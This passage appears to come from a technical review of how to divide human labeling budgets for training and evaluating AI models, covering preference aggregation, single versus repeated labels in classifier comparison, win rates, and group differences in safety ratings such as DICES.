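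Average utility takes the strength of preferences into account, but it assumes that a utility difference of 0.6 means as much for one person as for another. Choices alone cannot confirm this. The users who pick B 95% of the time might prefer it by 0.6 with β = 5, or by 0.2 with β = 15 because they read more carefully. Their labels would look the same in both cases, however often the developer repeated the comparison. In the second case, A is better on average, by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.10. Aiyer and Shao avoid the problem by assuming that everyone shares one known β, and they take no position on whether average utility is the right target.

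Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, and society respects unanimous preferences, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine how to put different people's utilities on one scale, but a rough scale can be enough. In the example, B stays ahead as long as its supporters' gain is above 0.45, so an overestimate of up to a quarter would not change the choice. When the two sides are closer, the choice depends on how the utilities are scaled, which is an assumption that collecting more labels cannot test.

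Matching the spread of views avoids comparing utilities between people, but the benefit depends on how the developer uses the result. Picking a response at random in proportion to its support gives fewer people what they want than always following the majority. The large gain comes from showing both responses or letting users choose, which requires knowing something about the user or asking them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also warns that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases, and that on highly contested issues a neutral answer may be better than one that reflects the population's views.

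Other targets protect the people who do worst. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their models for different types of user into one that limits the largest loss for any type. On survey questions from four countries, the largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Like average utility, this method has to put different groups' losses on a common scale. Shirali and colleagues use average utility throughout their analysis, but they regard the choice of target as a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

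## Test sets and the comparison of models

Developers also use human labels to test models, most often to find out which of two is better. These labels only have to put the two models in the right order, not train a model. Research on how to divide a test budget seems to conflict. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best, while researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google often recommend more than ten raters per item.

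### Finding the better classifier

Dorner and Hardt consider two binary classifiers. A reward model acts as a binary classifier when it predicts which of two responses raters prefer, so the result also applies to test sets of comparisons. The correct answer for each item is the one that most of the rater population would give, and each label is correct with probability q above one half. The developer picks the classifier that agrees with more of the test labels.

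Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the choice between them. Such an item scores +1 if the test label matches the better classifier's answer and −1 if it matches the worse one's. All other items score 0, and the developer picks the better classifier if the total is above zero. If the better classifier's accuracy is higher by ε and all errors are independent, the average score per item is (2q − 1)ε, where q is the probability that a test label is correct.

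Suppose the classifiers are right on 85% and 80% of items, and labels are right 70% of the time. An item scores +1 with probability 15.5% and −1 with probability 13.5%, for an average of 0.02. With 3,000 items labeled once, the expected total is 60 with a standard deviation of 29, and the developer picks the better classifier about 98% of the time. With 1,000 items, each labeled by a majority vote of three raters, the average score rises to 0.028, but the expected total falls to 28 with a standard deviation of 17, and the chance of picking the better classifier falls to 95%.

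The accuracy gap determines how many labels the developer needs, but not how to divide them. If the accuracies were 81% and 80%, a developer with 3,000 labels would identify the better classifier only about 65% of the time with single labels and 62% with votes of three. Identifying it 98% of the time would take roughly 80,000 single labels.

Classifiers usually make some of the same mistakes, which makes them easier to compare. If the better classifier in the first example were right on every item the worse one got right, plus another 5% of items, the two would disagree on 5% of items instead of 29%. About 550 single labels would then be enough.

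### The argument from large deviations

A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, already suggests the result. It limits the chance of picking the wrong classifier to at most

$$e^{-nE^2/2}$$

where E is the average score per item. As the earlier signal calculation showed, a vote of three multiplies E² by at most 2.25, but it cuts n to a third. The bound is therefore always lower for single labels. This is not yet a proof, because an upper limit can be far above the true error rate, and it could be further above for one design than for the other.

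Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly unlikely averages become rarer as a sample grows. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer fails to pick the better classifier when the average score over n items is zero or less, although its expected value is positive. For large n, the probability of this shrinks roughly like $e^{-nr}$, where r is a constant.
2. Because a score can only be +1, −1 or 0, with probabilities a, b and c, the constant has a simple formula, $r = -\ln(2\sqrt{ab}+c)$.
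3. For the price of one item with a vote of k labels, the developer can label k items once. Single labeling is therefore better if k times its r is larger than the r for votes.
4. If labels are coin tosses, a equals b and both sides are zero. Dorner and Hardt show that the side for single labels grows faster as q rises above one half, so it stays ahead.

In the example with accuracies of 85% and 80%, r is 0.00069 for a single label and 0.00140 for a vote of three. Three single labels on three different items give 0.00207, so a developer who uses votes of three needs about 50% more labels for the same reliability.

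Under the new bound, a test set can also reliably compare more models than under Hoeffding's inequality. In one case, the models and labels are 75% accurate, the best model is ten points better than the rest, and the developer has 1,500 examples with one label each. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee the right choice between even two models, while the new bound guarantees it among more than 17.

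Cramér's theorem only describes large samples, so the proof does not cover small budgets. Dorner and Hardt therefore calculated the exact chance of picking the better classifier in almost five billion settings. They varied the accuracy of the labels and classifiers, the number of items from 1 to 1,001 and the number of labels per vote from 3 to 11. Single labels did at least as well as votes wherever the proof's assumptions held, apart from differences of about one in a trillion that probably came from rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for every budget.

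### When votes are better for a test set

Extra votes can still be worthwhile when new items are expensive, as the earlier break-even prices showed. They also help when the developer wants to know a classifier's actual accuracy. Against labels that are right 70% of the time, classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 80% score 64% and 62%, which is the right order but far too low for both.

A more serious exception arises when label errors favour the worse classifier. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 15% of items and the worse one alone is right on 10%. Labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 85% on the second. With single labels, the worse classifier scores one point higher on average, so a larger test set makes the wrong choice more likely. With a majority vote of five raters per item, the better classifier leads by 0.6 points. Label errors can favour the worse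 classifier if it has trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels. Even so, single labels did better in two thirds of the settings in the search where label errors favoured the worse classifier.

Voting over several labels per item can also be better if it corrects more label errors on items that only the better classifier gets right than on items that only the worse one gets right. The theorem does not cover tasks with more than two categories, or buying a third label only when the first two disagree. Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample first, to improve the instructions and check that most raters give the intended answer.

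### More raters when disagreement matters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, do not assume that each item has one correct answer. They ask how a developer should divide a budget to get a statistically significant difference between two models when people disagree. Their simulator works as follows:

1. For each item, it draws the share of people who would give each answer, using a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
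2. It draws K human labels from those shares.
3. It draws K answers for model A from the same shares, so A imitates the population perfectly.
4. It mixes the shares with random noise and draws K answers for model B.
5. It scores both models against the human labels, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with simulations in which the models are equally good.

The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item. They fitted the simulator to four collections of real labels. Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments, D3code has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, and DICES is the set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings.

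The comparison used four metrics. Accuracy compares a model's most frequent answer with the raters' most frequent answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's share of each answer and the raters' share. Wins counts the items on which one model's shares are closer to the raters' than the other model's are. Kullback–Leibler divergence also compares shares, but it penalises a model heavily for rarely giving an answer that many raters give.

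The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when noise made up 30% of model B's mix, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
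| Jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the smallest budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. But for accuracy, one or two raters were best on four of the five rows. The exception has 12 possible answers, so it can take many raters to establish which is most common. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) likewise advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to measure the range of opinions. They therefore agree with Dorner and Hardt on majority accuracy.

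*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by an overlapping team, found a similar pattern for ratings on a numerical scale. More raters per item helped most when the metric was the average distance from the raters' mean, and at least 25 raters per item were necessary even with 1,000 items. More items helped most when the metric was the share of items on which one model came closer to that mean. If model A is 0.10 away from the mean on an item and model B is 0.12 away, a small change in A's distance often leaves A ahead, so extra raters stabilize a count of wins less than they stabilize an average distance.

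### Seven or eight items are a small test

The budgets for total variation cover very few items. With 1,000 labels and 120 raters per comment, the Toxicity test has about eight comments. The best design for job changes has a single tweet. Such small tests can work in the simulator because the simulator adds noise to model B on every item, which usually makes B a little worse on each one. Real models do better on some prompts and worse on others, and eight prompts cannot represent that variation. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not examine other kinds of noise or check their results by collecting new labels.

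Even in the simulator, the benefit of more raters can be small. In one set of simulations based on Toxicity, each test had 2,500 labels.

| Raters per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The values in the accuracy column fall partly because ties are common when there are few items. On total variation, 250 raters per item did about as well as one, and intermediate numbers of raters did worse.

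The best design also depends on whether the developer wants to detect a difference or measure its size. For total variation on Toxicity, DICES and D3code, the smallest p-values came with 80 to 140 raters per item, but the narrowest confidence intervals came with five to seven.

### The same models under two metrics

Suppose 70% of raters prefer one of the two responses in every comparison, and which response they prefer varies. Reward model X always predicts a 70% majority and picks the response most raters prefer in 90% of comparisons. Reward model Y always predicts that all raters agree and picks the response most raters prefer in 85%. X is better at predicting the majority, and its predicted shares are on average closer to the true shares.

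The developer has 3,000 labels and tries two metrics. The first is accuracy against the majority vote. The second is the average distance between the predicted share and the share in the labels, which is half the total variation. In the table, the two models' mistakes are assumed to be independent.

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Chance that accuracy favours X | X's average distance | Y's average distance |
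|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 99% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 97% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 200 | 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Single labels are best for measuring accuracy, but they favour the wrong model when the metric is the average distance between the predicted and observed shares of raters. With one label, the observed share is always 0 or 100%. If 70% of raters prefer one side and model X correctly predicts 70%, X is 30 points away from the label 70% of the time and 70 points away otherwise, or 42 points on average. If model Y predicts 100% for that side, it matches 70% of labels exactly and is 100 points away from the rest, or 30 points on average. Y scores better despite being overconfident, and more comparisons with one label each would only make the wrong result more certain.

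But a developer who cares about the spread of views doesn't always need several raters per comparison. If the metric is the squared distance, the randomness of a single label adds 0.21 to both models' expected scores. With one label per comparison, X then wins with a score of 0.23 against 0.36, where lower is better. The difference between two models' squared distances also depends linearly on the share of raters who chose each response, so the variance formula for estimating an average applies. When comparisons are free, one label per comparison is best.

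This works because reward models predict probabilities. Pandita and colleagues simulated models that only give answers, so the developer has to estimate each model's probabilities from repeated answers. In their simulator, K sets both the number of answers from each model and the number of human labels. Part of the benefit of a large K may therefore come from sampling the models more often, which costs much less than hiring raters.

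### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every label as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a follow-up from May 2026, instead resamples real labels and keeps track of who gave them. In the DICES simulations, one version draws raters separately for each conversation, while the other draws one group of raters and uses their labels on every conversation, so a strict rater affects the whole test.

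For the average distance between shares, the optimum mentioned earlier rose from 40 to 100 raters per conversation because the simulation kept the same group of raters. The study tested no number above 100, so the true optimum may be higher. Keeping the same group also made small differences between models much harder to detect. With noise in 20% of model B's answers, detecting the difference by accuracy on DICES took 25,000 labels when the simulation drew raters separately, and 50,000 were not enough with a fixed group.

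Toxicity raters worked in batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 labels, but one rater per comment remained best. On DICES, 40 raters per conversation were best even for accuracy, so accuracy did not always favour more items in these simulations.

The DICES result does not show that every conversation needs 100 raters. If every rater judges every item, the number of raters per item equals the number of people in the study (k = R), so including more people requires more labels on each item. Giving different items to different people removes this constraint. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for testing AI judges against human labels, results changed little when each person rated only a few items, although tests with few labels per item needed more items.

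A significant difference in one study also does not guarantee that a new group of raters would rank the models the same way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) takes pairs of studies that use the same method and measures how often every significant difference in the first study points the same way in the second. A cheaper check is to rank the models again using only some of the raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) scores stability this way, with 1 meaning that the ranking never changes.

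### Preference-based win rates

A common way to compare language models is to have raters choose between their responses and report how often each model wins. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a typical test. Raters compare each model's responses with those of a fixed competitor, and a tie counts as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

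A full test has 800 samples, and about 65 people take part on average. If each sample gets one label and there are no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the raters' overall tendencies also vary with a standard deviation of ten points, it rises to about 2.1. A win rate of 53% would then be compatible with no difference between the models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large preference datasets have such small margins that they need far more judgements than developers usually collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means that the test was too small to detect a difference.

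A win rate is an average over labels, so by the variance formula for averages, labelling a new prompt reduces its variance more than adding a second rater to an existing one when prompts are free. Taking a majority vote on each prompt before averaging would also change what the win rate measures. If 60% of raters prefer the new model's response on every prompt, its win rate is 60% with single labels but about 65% with majority votes of three raters.

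Taking a majority vote on each prompt can change which model wins. Suppose 51% of raters prefer the new model on 60% of prompts, and 90% prefer the old one on the rest. The new model gets only 35% of the labels but wins the majority on 60% of prompts. Neither figure measures average benefit. A developer who wants to know the share of prompts won by majority needs many raters per prompt, about 10,000 to establish a 51% majority with reasonable confidence.

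Using the same prompts for every model can save more labels than changing the number of raters. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends this because differences between prompts can otherwise look like differences between models. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of beating the competitor on half the prompts and a 5% chance on the rest. If the same prompts favor both models, using the same prompts for both cuts the variance of the difference between their win rates by about 80%. With chances of 70% and 30%, it cuts the variance by only 16%, because most of the variation then comes from the raters.

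Changing the mix of prompts may help less. Lee shows that if all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, sampling each kind in proportion to its share works nearly as well as any other way of dividing the labels. Carefully curated test sets did make differences easier to detect, partly because they reduced the variance between prompts by a factor of 1.5.

### Safety ratings and groups

For safety ratings, an average over all raters can hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose a quarter of users belong to a group in which 90% find a reply unsafe, while 15% of other users do. Overall, 34% find it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe" and a classifier that predicts "safe" is scored as correct. More raters would make the majority label more certain, but they would reveal the problem only if the developer also recorded each rater's group.

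Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the data in *DICES Dataset* to show such differences. In the main part, 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining labels, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

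Because all the raters saw the same conversations, differences between groups cannot come from one group receiving harder cases. Raters also agreed more within some groups than within others. But even with 104 raters, the groups were small, with 22 Latine and 25 white raters, for example. If a third of each of these two groups finds a conversation unsafe, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With the usual three to five raters per conversation, some groups would have no raters.

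The best way to divide the labels depends on what the developer wants to know about the groups. To find out whether one group considers a model less safe on average, the developer needs many people from that group and many conversations, but one label per conversation from each group is enough. To find conversations on which the groups disagree, the developer needs several labels per conversation from every group. With ten raters from each of four groups, 30,000 labels cover 750 conversations.

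Adding more raters also does not settle whose judgement should count. In DICES, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not in 30% of conversations, and the majority considered it unsafe and the expert did not in 4%. With about 100 raters per conversation, chance alone is unlikely to explain most of these differences. A safety classifier could therefore beat another on the expert labels and lose to it on the majority labels, however many more people rated each conversation.
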